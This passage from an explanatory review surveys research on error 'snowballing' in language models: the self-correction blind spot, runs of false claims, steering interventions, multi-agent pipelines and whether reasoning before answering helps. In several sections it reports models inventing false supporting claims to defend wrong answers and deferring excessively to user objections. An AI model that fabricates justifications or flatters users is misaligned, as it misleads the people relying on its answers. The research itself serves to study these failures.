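| Claude Sonnet 4 | School maths | 97.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Harder maths | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34.4% |

The averages are 52.5% for Haiku and 41.4% for Sonnet. Sonnet did better than Haiku on every task when the user made the mistake, but it left more of its own trivial errors uncorrected. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 in May 2025, so these results don't cover the closed models of 2026.

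Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can be large even when a model can't fix most of the errors. On the harder maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B got 18.1% right with the error in the user's message and 2.0% with the error in its own response. That gives a blind spot of 88.9%, even though the model failed on more than four fifths of the problems in both cases. The test also doesn't require the model to notice the mistake in the user's message, since it can reach the right answer by solving the problem again from the beginning.

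Moving the error from the model's response to the user's message also changes two things at once: who appears to have made the error, and whether the model has to write more. The model has to write something in the new turn that follows a user's message, but it can stop after an error in its own response. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate these two effects.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, give some evidence that models are more confident in an answer simply because it appears to be their own. They showed six open models multiple-choice questions, each with one of its answer options placed in either the user's message or the model's turn, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher for answers in the model's turn, depending on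 how the researchers asked. The researchers tried all four options for each question, so the models hadn't chosen most of the answers that they rated higher in their own turn. The effect varied a lot, and for Llama 3.1 70B it was below three points with two of the three ways of asking.

The blind spot explains only part of snowballing. A model that writes "The answer is 3" and stops has failed to correct an error, but it hasn't made a false claim to support it. If the model leaves the wrong answer in place and keeps writing, that answer makes an explanation that fits it more probable.

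### Why correction is rare

Tsui traces the blind spot mainly to the examples developers use for fine-tuning. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hold on". In five widely used collections of ordinary examples, the median number per example was zero, and at least 95% of examples had at most one. Two large collections of text from reasoning models had medians of 30 and 170. Length probably explains some of this difference, because longer examples have more room for such words.

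To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections. This reduced the average blind spot by 76.0%:

| Questions | Correct with own error, before | Correct with own error, after | Blind spot, before | Blind spot, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 13.6% | 61.9% | 82.9% | 8.8% |
| School maths | 1.9% | 36.3% | 97.1% | 34.7% |
| Harder maths | 2.0% | 23.2% | 88.9% | 21.2% |

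Over 98% of the examples came from non-mathematical sources, so the model probably didn't improve by learning more maths. Some of the reduction is due to the ratio, because the model became less accurate on trivial and school-level questions when the error was in the user's message. But it also corrected far more of the errors in its own response, and that can't be an artefact of the ratio.

The training data can't be the whole explanation, though. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models to work both with and without a long chain of thought, so they had learned from plenty of text that contains corrections. The blind spot remained when the chain of thought was switched off. In that setting, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer after an error in its own response in 11.7% of cases, compared with 84.3% when it could reason first. So a model can learn to correct itself and still do so only in some settings.

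#### A direction for who is speaking

Tsui also looked for the difference inside two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which it updates from layer to layer. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of the error, once with the error in the model's response and once with it in the user's message. The average difference between the two sets of activations is a direction in activation space, which he calls the conversational-role direction.

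Subtracting this direction while the model processed its own error made the model's internal representation of the error more like that of a user's error. On the school-level problems, Llama's accuracy rose from 1.9% to 25.8% at a moderate strength and 31.4% at a higher one. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. The direction also worked on the other two sets of questions, although Tsui had calculated it only from the school-level ones.

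This is good evidence that the model's representation of who is speaking affects whether it corrects an error. It doesn't explain the whole gap, since Llama reached 65.2% when the error actually was in the user's message. At the highest strength, Llama sometimes produced the marker that opens an assistant's turn before it corrected the error, as if its own words were a message to answer. That strength also reduced its accuracy on the trivial questions from 48.6% to 27.3%.

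#### Adding "Wait"

Tsui got a larger effect from a much simpler change, adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's response. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Mean accuracy on the school-level problems rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% the models achieved when the error was in the user's message. Adding "But" or "However" raised accuracy to about 60%.

The invented example shows why this could work. "Wait" had a probability of only 1% after the wrong answer, so the model would rarely have written it. Once someone else adds it, the model continues from a different prefix, and in ordinary text "Wait" often introduces a correction. The word contains no information about what the error is or how to fix it.

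Tsui checked whether "Wait" worked by making the error look like the user's. "Wait" barely moved the activations along the conversational-role direction in either model, so it seems to work in a different way. Because every item in the three sets contained an error, the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) propose a mathematical explanation for both the blind spot and the effect of "Wait". They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's activations that is repeatedly multiplied by a matrix as the text continues. The matrix's spectral radius, ρ, is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, and it determines whether the disturbance grows or shrinks in the long run. Multiplying a number by 1.2 ten times makes it about six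 times as large, while multiplying it by 0.8 ten times reduces it to about a tenth. According to their theory, a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, and a word such as "Wait" triggers a correction if its effect on the activations exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

Petrova and Vejsiu's explanation for the success of "Wait" is inconsistent with their own theory. They use ρ = 0.95, which gives a threshold of about 0.026, and estimate the strength of "Wait" at 0.243. But their theory predicts no blind spot when ρ is 0.95, so "Wait" would have nothing to fix. For models that do have a blind spot, the threshold is zero or negative, and any word should work. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that the threshold has no meaning in that range, yet still present it as an explanation of Tsui's result. Their theory gives little reason to revise the explanation based on training data and conversational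 role.

### Errors the models made themselves

Tsui's main figures come from errors that he placed in the response. His results for models' own errors are much less striking, and they don't match the original snowballing experiment well. He took mistakes that three open models of seven or eight billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and put each one in the user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, whereas Zhang and colleagues' three models had rejected about two thirds or more of their own false claims.

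The samples were small, and the 4.3% is six corrections out of 138, but sampling error can't explain such a large difference. The choice of tasks probably explains much of it. Zhang and colleagues' separate checks were much easier than the original questions, requiring little more than a division or a search of a short list. Many of Tsui's natural errors came from long solutions to maths problems, including competition problems. When he left out two sets of especially difficult problems, the models corrected between 10.5% and 12.5% of their maths errors in the same collection, compared with between 6.1% and 9.9% when those sets were included.

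The two studies also counted success differently. Zhang and colleagues asked about one isolated claim and required only that the model reject it. Tsui showed the model its whole mistaken answer and required a correct final answer, so a model could notice a wrong step and still fail because it couldn't solve the problem. Moving the answer to the user's message leaves it in the prefix, where it can still influence what the model writes, while a separate check removes it from the prefix.

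Inserted errors can appear in problems the model would normally get right, whereas its own errors are concentrated in problems it finds difficult. *Self-Correction Bench* therefore includes many errors that a model can fix, while many natural errors are ones it can't. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that this concentration increases as models improve, with stronger models making "deeper" errors that resist correction. If so, tests with inserted errors may become less informative about the mistakes better models make.

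Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower limit on the share of errors that models had the knowledge to catch. That is reasonable, because a model that fails to correct an error in the user's message may lack the knowledge or may still be following the wrong solution. The 64.5% measures how strongly the location of an error affects correction, under conditions that make correction possible. For the same reason, it can't be an estimate of how many ordinary mistakes a model could fix if it tried.

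Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, avoided much of this problem by using errors the models made themselves and keeping only those the model could recognise. They asked three open models of seven or eight billion parameters questions such as naming a politician born in New York City. If a model gave a wrong name, such as Hillary Clinton, they asked it separately where she was born. They kept the error only if the model's reply contradicted its original answer. Then they put the wrong name back after the question and let the model continue.

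Llama 3.1 8B did best, retracting 25.8% of its wrong answers to questions of this kind. Olmo 2 7B did worst, retracting 1.5% when the question asked for a child of a particular celebrity. The models had passed a separate check on every error in the test, yet they didn't retract most of them. This confirms that the failure isn't limited to errors a researcher inserted, although Yang and Jia tested wrong answers and not false claims made in support of them.

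Llama often stopped as soon as it had given the name. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" to keep the sentence going, its retraction rate on the questions about birthplace and profession rose from 25.8% to 57.4%. The rate hardly changed on the questions about celebrities. Stopping early therefore explains only some failures to correct an error.

### What happens inside the model

Yang and Jia found evidence that when a model fails to retract a wrong answer, it often does not represent that answer internally as false. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations to distinguish true from false answers to other questions. When they applied it to the models' own answers, the probe was poor at separating right from wrong but much better at predicting which answers the models would retract. Just after a model had written a wrong name, its activations often resembled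 those that normally accompany a true answer.

Pushing these activations towards "false" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, and pushing them towards "true" brought retractions close to zero. The push towards "false" made the models retract correct answers too, so it didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a version of the test with Llama, about half of the retracted answers had been correct.

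*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found a similar split in larger and newer models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it had to decide whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". For four models without a long chain of thought, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 4 31B, the ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. The same was true of four reasoning models.

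Models' confidence ratings in words scored between 0.53 and 0.65 at separating correct from incorrect answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They typically scored 0.13 higher at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer. In Gemma, activations recorded just after the answer already predicted this decision, before the prompt had mentioned it. So a model's stated confidence may be a better guide to whether it will stand by an answer than to whether the answer is true.

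Both studies suggest that just after a model answers, it may make little use of knowledge that a separate check brings out. Neither shows that writing the answer caused this. The model's activations might already have favoured a wrong name before it wrote that name, which would explain both the error and the failure to retract it.

### When the model gets a second turn

The Google DeepMind experiment on city latitudes comes closer to showing cause and effect, because it kept the question the same and changed only whether Gemma 3 12B was shown its first answer. Gemma switched less often when that answer was visible, and the difference was largest when the advice opposed it. In those cases, Gemma switched 85.0% of the time with the answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. Without any advice, the overall averages imply that it switched in about 12% of cases with the answer hidden and none with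 it visible.

Kumaran and colleagues tested several explanations, including that Gemma simply copied the visible answer without looking at the question again. They asked Gemma which of two numbers was even and replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases, but changed its own answer in only 8.8% when that was left in place, so it wasn't just copying. The effect also didn't depend on Gemma recalling the latitudes from training, since it was about as strong when the cities were fictional and the prompt listed all their latitudes.

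The same words had more influence when they seemed to be the model's own, both in this experiment and in those by Tsui and by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, showing that answer made no significant difference. Gemma switched in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

Gemma overreacted to opposing advice even when it could see its first answer. Its confidence still moved about twice as far as Bayes' rule would justify, after the researchers allowed for the boost from seeing that answer. Supporting advice had close to the right effect. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that approval training may have made the model too deferential, a separate cause from its attachment to its own answer. GPT-4o showed both tendencies. The early reasoning model o1-preview also stuck more closely to an answer it could see, though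 the researchers couldn't measure its confidence.

This combination could explain why a model defends a wrong answer at length and then drops it as soon as the user objects. Within a single response, the model gets no objections and has only its own earlier words to go on, which it tends to overvalue.

The two-turn design can show that seeing an earlier answer makes the model more likely to keep it, but it is less certain how far this applies within a single response. When the earlier answer was hidden, some of the switching was probably random, because the software sampled a new answer each time. Showing the answer may have removed that randomness. Keeping an answer is also the right choice when it is correct, as it was about three quarters of the time. Because Gemma gave only a letter, the experiment can't show whether the same tendency would make it invent a fact to support its choice.

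The second prompt also included a statement that Gemma could change its answer, which a model doesn't normally get in the middle of a response. This may be why Gemma corrected most of the planted errors about even numbers, whereas Llama 3.1 8B corrected only 13.6% of the trivial errors in its own response in Tsui's test. The models and questions differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would give the same model the same errors, once in the middle of its response and once in a new turn with an invitation to reconsider.

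## How one false claim makes the next more likely, and the effect of model size

A short answer has room for only a few false claims in its defence, but a biography or a report can contain dozens, and each could become a premise for later ones.

Errors would add up in a long response even if none of them influenced another. A model that gets each claim right with an independent probability of 99% has only an even chance of writing 69 claims without a mistake. If errors also build on one another, the error rate itself should rise after a false claim. The usual way to measure this is the relative risk:

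relative risk = P(next claim false | this claim false) ÷ P(next claim false | this claim true)

A value of 1 means that a false claim says nothing about the next one.

### False claims come in runs

Chakrabarti tested 11 open models without a long chain of thought. Six were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the others came from the OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families. For three benchmarks, the models wrote biographies (FActScore), answers on general topics (LongFact++), and descriptions of things people had asked chatbots about (WildHallucinations). Claude split each response into separate claims and looked for evidence, on the web for the first two benchmarks and in a fixed set of pages for the third. A claim without support counted as false.

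The relative risks come from the four smallest Qwen3 models on LongFact++. Hard topics produce many false claims, which would raise the ratio by themselves, so Chakrabarti also calculated it using only responses that contained both true and false claims:

| Model | Next claim false, after a true claim | Next claim false, after a false claim | Difference | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 points | 1.08 |
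| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 points | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 21 points | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 21 points | 1.71 |

Apart from rounding, the rates match the reported ratios. The 1.71 is for the 8B model, so it gives no information about the two largest Qwen3 models. A smaller rerun on 32 prompts included the 14B model. When the models always picked the most probable token, the relative risk was highest at 4B (2.14) and lower at 8B (1.66) and 14B (1.79). It was above 1 at every size but didn't rise steadily with model size.

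### Does one false claim cause the next?

Leaving out responses that were entirely true or entirely false doesn't fully control for hard topics. Suppose that each claim has a 20% chance of being false in half of the responses and an 80% chance in the other half. Nearly all long responses would contain both true and false claims, so few would be left out. The next claim would be false 32% of the time after a true claim and 68% of the time after a false one. The relative risk would be 2.1, even though no claim had influenced another.

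Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, controlled for this better. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and measured the correlation between errors in neighbouring claims, after subtracting each response's error rate. The correlation was only about 0.1, and there was no significant correlation between claims further apart. The difference column in the table above is roughly the same measure without that subtraction, and is about 0.2 for the three larger models.

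Zhao and colleagues also falsified the first sentence of each biography and let GPT-4o continue. In one example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The share of correct claims in the second sentence fell from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the share in all the text after the first sentence rose from 90.8% to 91.2%.

They did find that longer biographies were less accurate, but they attribute this mainly to GPT-4o running out of facts it could recall reliably. When it wrote 400 words on a person's early life and another 400 on their career, 86.0% of its claims were correct. When it covered both topics in each response, with 200 words on each, 88.3% were correct.

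This is good evidence against the idea that any error makes everything after it less accurate. It is weaker evidence against snowballing, because a model doesn't have to justify a wrong birthday, and little else in a biography depends on it. But 9677 is prime, so a model that says it isn't can justify that only by making up factors.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a simple adding task to show that errors can also spread without supporting one another. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. In each turn, the model received one of these words and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced some of the model's earlier totals with wrong ones, then checked whether it added correctly at turn 100. They checked the addition starting from whatever total the model had last given, so a wrong total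 didn't automatically make the next answer wrong.

The more wrong totals the history contained, the more often the models added incorrectly. This was true even of very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were almost perfect when the history was correct. Missing knowledge can't explain the result, because the prompt contained every number.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model continues the pattern in its context, so many previous mistakes make another more likely. This resembles the exposure bias described earlier, but it doesn't involve justifying a wrong answer. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer.

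### Disagreement with a stronger model

Chakrabarti explains runs of false claims by comparing each tested model with a stronger one, usually a larger model from the same family. For each candidate token x, the disagreement is:

δ(x) = log P(x | tested model) − log P(x | stronger model)

A positive value means that the tested model considers the token more likely than the stronger model does. The average of δ, weighted by the tested model's probabilities, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Chakrabarti calls this average the bias and the variance of δ the risk. The two are related by an identity:

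average of δ² = bias² + risk

For example, suppose a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% to three possible years for an event, while the stronger model assigns 25%, 25% and 50%. The values of δ are 0.69, 0 and −0.69. The bias is 0.17, its square is 0.03, and the risk is 0.33. The models differ little on average, but they differ considerably on two of the years.

The identity holds for any two models, so it can't by itself explain why false claims occur. Both terms also measure disagreement with another model, and that model may be wrong.

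#### Why uncertainty drops after a false claim

A model's uncertainty is the entropy of its next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when only one is possible. In Qwen3-8B, this entropy averaged 0.57 just before the first false claim, rose to 1.39 at the start of that claim, and then fell back to about 0.63. Half of the increase disappeared in less than one token.

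For example, a model may assign similar probabilities to several years for a judge's appointment, but once it has written "2009", the rest of the sentence is easy to predict. Entropy measures only how predictable the next token is, so it can be just as low in a false sentence as in a true one.

The disagreement with the stronger model faded more slowly. Its spread, the square root of the risk, took 4.4 tokens to lose half of its increase in Qwen3-8B. Chakrabarti argues that the false claim is now part of the prefix and continues to affect later tokens, even though the model no longer appears uncertain.

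The difference is real but lasts only a few tokens, about the length of a short phrase. Both measures then settled at about 10% above their earlier levels. When Chakrabarti used DeepSeek-V3, from a different family, as the stronger model, the half-lives averaged 1.5 tokens for the spread and 0.4 for the entropy. Such a brief difference is a weak basis for explaining errors that continue through a long response.

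#### Detectors that rely on uncertainty

Some hallucination detectors ask a model the same question many times and measure semantic entropy, which is how much the meaning of its answers varies. Chakrabarti compared each false claim with 25 other responses to the same prompt. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for a false claim that directly followed another than for the first one in a run, so the detector gave a weaker warning. There were also nearly four times as many of these later claims as first ones.

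Part of this drop may come from the method. The other responses started from the original prompt, so most of them probably didn't contain the first false claim or details that followed from it. The scoring treats 25 responses that don't address a claim as complete agreement, which gives an entropy of zero. The comparison also covers only false claims. A detector could still separate true claims from false ones if true claims scored even lower, and Chakrabarti doesn't claim to have tested how well it does that.

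### Changing a few words to prevent later errors

To test whether this disagreement causes false claims, Chakrabarti ran each tested model alongside its stronger reference. A program watched for places where the stronger model favoured a token that the tested model rated unusually low. There, it changed the tested model's probabilities p(x) for a window of two tokens:

new probability of x ∝ p(x) × exp[−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x)]

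Here μ is the average disagreement and λ sets the strength of the change. The squared term reduces the risk by making a token less likely if its δ is far from the average in either direction. Because ν keeps the average at μ, the change does not reduce the bias.

In the rest of the response, the share of false claims fell from 34.6% to 12.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 60.6% to 39.4% for OLMo 3 7B. Across six models, the relative reduction ranged from 35% to 74%. These figures are optimistic because Chakrabarti chose the best settings for each model after seeing the results. The Qwen3 and OLMo tests also used only about 20 responses per model.

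The method probably brings in information that the tested model lacks. Chakrabarti argues that the method doesn't pass on the stronger model's answer, because it keeps the average disagreement fixed and suppresses some tokens that the stronger model favors. But the stronger model still determines where to intervene and scores every candidate. If it gives a false name a probability near zero, δ for that name can be far above average, and the name becomes less likely. That information couldn't have come from the tested model's own probabilities.

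Increasing the risk instead of reducing it gave little or no benefit in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, so consulting a stronger model isn't enough on its own. But this doesn't show that the tested models knew the facts. Chakrabarti describes the result as an upper limit on what such a method could achieve, not a method ready for use.

The program also intervened throughout the response, on 16 to 48 tokens on average, so it could correct later claims directly without reducing the first claim's influence.

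A narrower version of the intervention changed only the tokens between one false claim and the next claim, and it prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. However, Chakrabarti had selected cases in which the second claim was false, so any change to the text could only improve the result. After a false claim, Qwen3-8B's next claim is true about half of the time anyway. Having the model write the claim again might therefore have prevented about half of these errors, compared with the 33% to 39% that the intervention prevented. A control that changed the same tokens at random would show whether reducing the risk prevents any additional errors.

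### Are bigger models less reliable?

Chakrabarti's abstract opens with the claim that "bigger language models are less reliable." Here, "less reliable" means that accuracy falls faster from the beginning of a response to the end, relative to where it started, not that bigger models make more false claims overall. For Qwen3-32B, the fitted share of false claims in biographies rises from 13.8% to about 45%, an increase of 31.7 percentage points, or 229.6% of the starting share.

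The same calculation for all six Qwen3 models gives a different picture of their reliability:

| Model | False at start | False at end | Rise in points | Rise relative to start | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 97.0% | 98.6% | 1.6 | 1.6% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% | 95.3% | 5.2 | 5.8% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.5% | 92.2% | 25.7 | 38.7% | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 69.2% | 26.8 | 63.2% | 3.1 |
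| Qwen3-14B | 15.8% | 35.9% | 20.1 | 127.2% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.8% | 45.5% | 31.7 | 229.6% | 5.2 |

Qwen3-0.6B starts with 97% false claims, so that share can rise by at most 3.1% in relative terms. For Qwen3-32B, the maximum relative rise is 625%. Chakrabarti's headline figure is a 39-fold growth in degradation, from 5.8% for the 1.7B model to 229.6% for the 32B model. Much of that growth reflects the models' different starting points.

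The odds of a false claim (the share of false claims divided by the share of true ones) are less sensitive to this limit. Over a response, they grow by a factor of 2.3 for the 1.7B model, 5.9 for the 4B model and 5.2 for the 32B model. This factor does not rise steadily with model size from 4B upwards.

On LongFact++, larger models make a smaller share of false claims at both the start and the end of the response. The share at the end falls with every increase in size, from about 72% for the 0.6B model to 28% for the 32B model. The best support for Chakrabarti's claim comes from WildHallucinations, where the share rises from 45% to about 85% over the response for the 32B model, and from 54% to about 70% for the 14B model. However, that benchmark used only 48 subjects, and the results for different sizes vary a lot.

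The effect of model size on the conditional rates also depends on the measure used. From 1.7B to 8B, the relative risk of a false claim after another false claim, rather than after a true one, rises from 1.40 to 1.71, but the absolute difference is 20 or 21 percentage points at each size. The ratio grows because false claims become less common after true ones. The trend reverses when true claims are counted instead. A false claim reduces the chance that the next one is true from 52% to 32% in the 1.7B model, a relative drop of 38%, and from 71% to 50% in the 8B model, a relative drop of 30%.

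Chakrabarti also reports that risk's share of the squared disagreement rises from 31% at 1.7B parameters to 49% at 14B. This happens because bias shrinks faster than risk as models grow, though both shrink. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that larger models usually make fewer false claims but still make more of them as a response continues.

### False statements from outside the model

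*PHRBench* (2026) tests how models respond to a false statement that someone else has put in the prompt. It has 460 questions on chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one true statement and either three or ten false ones. One question is which of four alcohols has the highest boiling point, and one of its false statements is that more branched alcohols have stronger intermolecular forces and so boil at higher temperatures.

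Across 18 models, accuracy was on average 7.7 percentage points lower with a false statement than with a true one. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, from 61.6% to 44.7%. The comparison is with a true statement, not with the question alone, so some of the gap may come from the true statement raising accuracy.

The models rarely corrected the false statement and then answered correctly. Eleven of the 18 did so in fewer than 10% of responses, and the highest rate was 24.9%, for Qwen3-235B-A22B. GPT-5.2 explicitly corrected the statement in 3.7% of its responses, accepted it in 41.1%, and worked around it in the rest. Working around a false statement can still lead to the right answer, so a low correction rate doesn't mean a model was always misled.

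*PHRBench* also presents larger models as more vulnerable, but this again depends on how the loss is measured. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the loss in accuracy doubles from 4.0 points at 1.5B to 8.0 at 72B, though both losses are between 15% and 16% of the model's original accuracy. The proportional loss does grow in two other families, from 5% for Qwen3-8B to 19% for Qwen3-235B-A22B, and from 7% for the 8B version of Llama 3.1 to 15% for the 70B version. So larger models may be more easily misled in some families, but not in all.

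Changing only the statement makes cause and effect easier to establish, but the results don't measure how much damage a model's own false claim does. As with Tsui's inserted errors, they may not carry over to a model's own mistakes, which occur mostly on questions it finds difficult and appear in its own output rather than in the user's message.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed a wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's earlier turns. For maths and coding, the wrong answer was usually the tested model's own most common mistake. Performance fell by 38% in maths and 40% in coding for models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found performance drops of 10% to 20% in 11 models when the context contained failed attempts. The new solutions had errors similar in structure to those in the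 failed attempts, and a model could be affected even after correctly identifying an attempt as wrong.

When several models work in sequence, one model's error becomes part of the next model's input. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested this with a financial analysis pipeline of four AI agents. The first extracted numbers, the second did calculations with them, the third wrote a report and the fourth reviewed it. The researchers planted 346 wrong figures in the first stage. GPT-4o, checking without the source documents, detected 72.0% of the errors after that stage, then 60.4%, 53.2% and 50.9% after the later ones. A wrong cost figure is easier to check than a growth rate calculated from it or a paragraph explaining that growth. Some of the decline may also have occurred because errors disappeared before the later checks. In a similar pipeline without checks, only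 60.7% of the planted errors survived to the final report. Adding checks against the sources after every stage of that pipeline reduced survival to 16.2%, compared with 58.4% for a single check at the end. Timing alone doesn't explain this difference, because the early checks also passed corrections to the next agent, which the final check couldn't do.

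## Whether reasoning before the answer helps

If a stated answer shapes everything a model writes after it, an obvious remedy is to have the model write the answer last. This could reduce the number of wrong answers, or it could make a model less likely to defend a wrong answer with claims it would otherwise reject. The two effects multiply:

share of responses with a snowballed claim = share with a wrong answer × share of wrong answers that come with a snowballed claim

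A method can therefore greatly reduce the total just by helping the model get more questions right, even if the model defends its remaining errors as often as before. That is roughly what happened when researchers first tried having models reason before answering in 2023.

### A step-by-step prompt

Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the end of each of their 1,500 questions. Writing out the steps lets a model make many passes through its layers before it answers, instead of one. The responses no longer followed a fixed pattern, so the researchers reviewed them by hand. They then ran the same separate check on any claims that supported a mistake.

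| Model | Prompt | Wrong answers (of 1,500) | Wrong answers with a snowballed claim | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Original | 902 | 619 | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Step by step | 141 | 123 | 87.2% |
| GPT-4 | Original | 1,251 | 1,086 | 86.8% |
| GPT-4 | Step by step | 58 | 55 | 94.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Original | 1,000 | 946 | 94.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | Step by step | 1,003 | 937 | 93.4% |

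When the models reasoned before answering, GPT-4's average error rate fell from 83.40% to 3.87%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 60.13% to 9.40%. Both models answered every senator question correctly. Snowballed claims also became rare, but only because there were so few errors left to justify. GPT-4 still rejected about 95% of the false claims behind its remaining errors, so reasoning first did not make it less likely to support a mistake once it had made one.

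On flight questions, the share of its false claims that GPT-3.5 rejected fell from 96.6% to 88.5%. Its overall share rose because the mix of errors changed. Of its 141 remaining errors, 139 were on flights, where the share had been high from the start.

Asking Llama 2 to reason in steps before answering didn't lower its average error rate, which stayed near 67%. Its error rate fell from 97.4% to 87.2% on flights and from 53.0% to 40.0% on senators, but rose from 49.6% to 73.4% on primes.

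One of GPT-3.5's flight errors shows how a claim can snowball inside the reasoning. At step 3, it wrote that there were three options from city E and listed flights to N, B and C. Only the flights to N and B existed. Zhang and colleagues think the word "three" led the model to invent the flight to C, since the list then needed a third item. At step 4, GPT-3.5 called that flight the only option that could lead to the destination. In a new session, it correctly said that the flight didn't exist. Moving the final answer to the end couldn't have prevented this error, because the model had committed to a number in the middle of its reasoning.

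### Three problems in one question

The researchers then combined three problems in each question, for example by asking which of three states had ever had a senator from a particular university. They kept the step-by-step prompt and tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Average error returned to 60.20% for GPT-3.5 and 56.87% for GPT-4.

A question with three parts offers more chances to go wrong, but that can't explain the increase. If each part were as easy as it was alone, the error rate could be at most three times as high:

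| Model and questions | Wrong, one problem | Three times that rate | Wrong, three problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, primes | 0.4% | 1.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-3.5, senators | 0.0% | 0.0% | 39.6% |
| GPT-3.5, flights | 27.8% | 83.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-4, primes | 7.4% | 22.2% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4, senators | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4, flights | 4.2% | 12.6% | 40.0% |

Zhang and colleagues read the responses and found that the models had gone back to committing to an answer early, despite the instruction to think step by step. The result therefore shows that this prompt did not reliably get the models to reason before answering. It doesn't show that such reasoning fails on harder questions, especially since the researchers did not report how the models did on the combined questions without the prompt.

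The wording of the questions may also have contributed. Asking "Which of the following states have ever had senators" from a certain university suggests that at least one has, but the correct answer was always none. For the prime questions, the researchers drew the test numbers from primes, but the paper's example asks whether any of 2171, 2843 and 1289 is not prime, and 2171 is 13 times 167. This error is probably only in the example.

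About 77% of each model's wrong answers came with a snowballed claim. That is lower than GPT-4's 95% on single problems, but there were far more wrong answers, so the number of snowballed claims rose from 55 to 656.

### Swapping the order

A step-by-step prompt changes both how much a model writes and whether it reasons before answering. Newer experiments always ask for an answer and reasoning, and vary only which comes first.

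*Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called ReasonOrderQA. Each of its 1,000 problems hides a few numbers in about 1,000 tokens of filler, in sentences such as "The secret key X is 42". The model has to find the numbers and put them into a formula. The formulas have four levels of difficulty, from X + Y + Z to (X − Y × Z) × W.

Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, solved 91.8% of the problems when it reasoned first and 29.4% when it answered first. It could solve most of the problems, but only when it wrote out its reasoning before answering.

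This is strong evidence that the requested order matters, but not that the order of writing causes the effect. An instruction to answer first might also make a model reason less carefully, or put it in an unfamiliar situation. These explanations are hard to separate in a left-to-right model, because it writes text in the order the text appears on the page.

Diffusion language models make it possible to separate them. At each step, LLaDA 8B, which its developers trained as a diffusion model from the start, predicts every blank on the page but keeps only the prediction it is most confident of. If the answer has to appear at the top, LLaDA can leave that space blank, fill in some of the reasoning below it, and come back. Yu and colleagues could also make the same model fill in the page from left to right, or in random order:

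| Model and writing order | Right, reasoning first | Right, answer first | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, left to right | 91.8% | 29.4% | 62.4 |
| LLaDA, most confident first | 69.0% | 57.3% | 11.7 |
| LLaDA, random order | 60.1% | 51.1% | 9.0 |
| LLaDA, left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% | 16.8 |

LLaDA's accuracy fell much less than Qwen's when the answer had to come first, and it fell more when LLaDA had to write from left to right. Both results fit the idea that writing order is a cause of the drop. In the usual setting, LLaDA also filled in harder answers later, from about step 10 of 256 for the easiest to about step 203 for the hardest.

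The left-to-right control also shows that writing order explains only part of the difference between the two models. Under that control, LLaDA had to commit to an answer as early as Qwen did, yet it lost only about a quarter as many points. Its loss was smaller because it scored higher than Qwen when answering immediately and lower when it could reason first.

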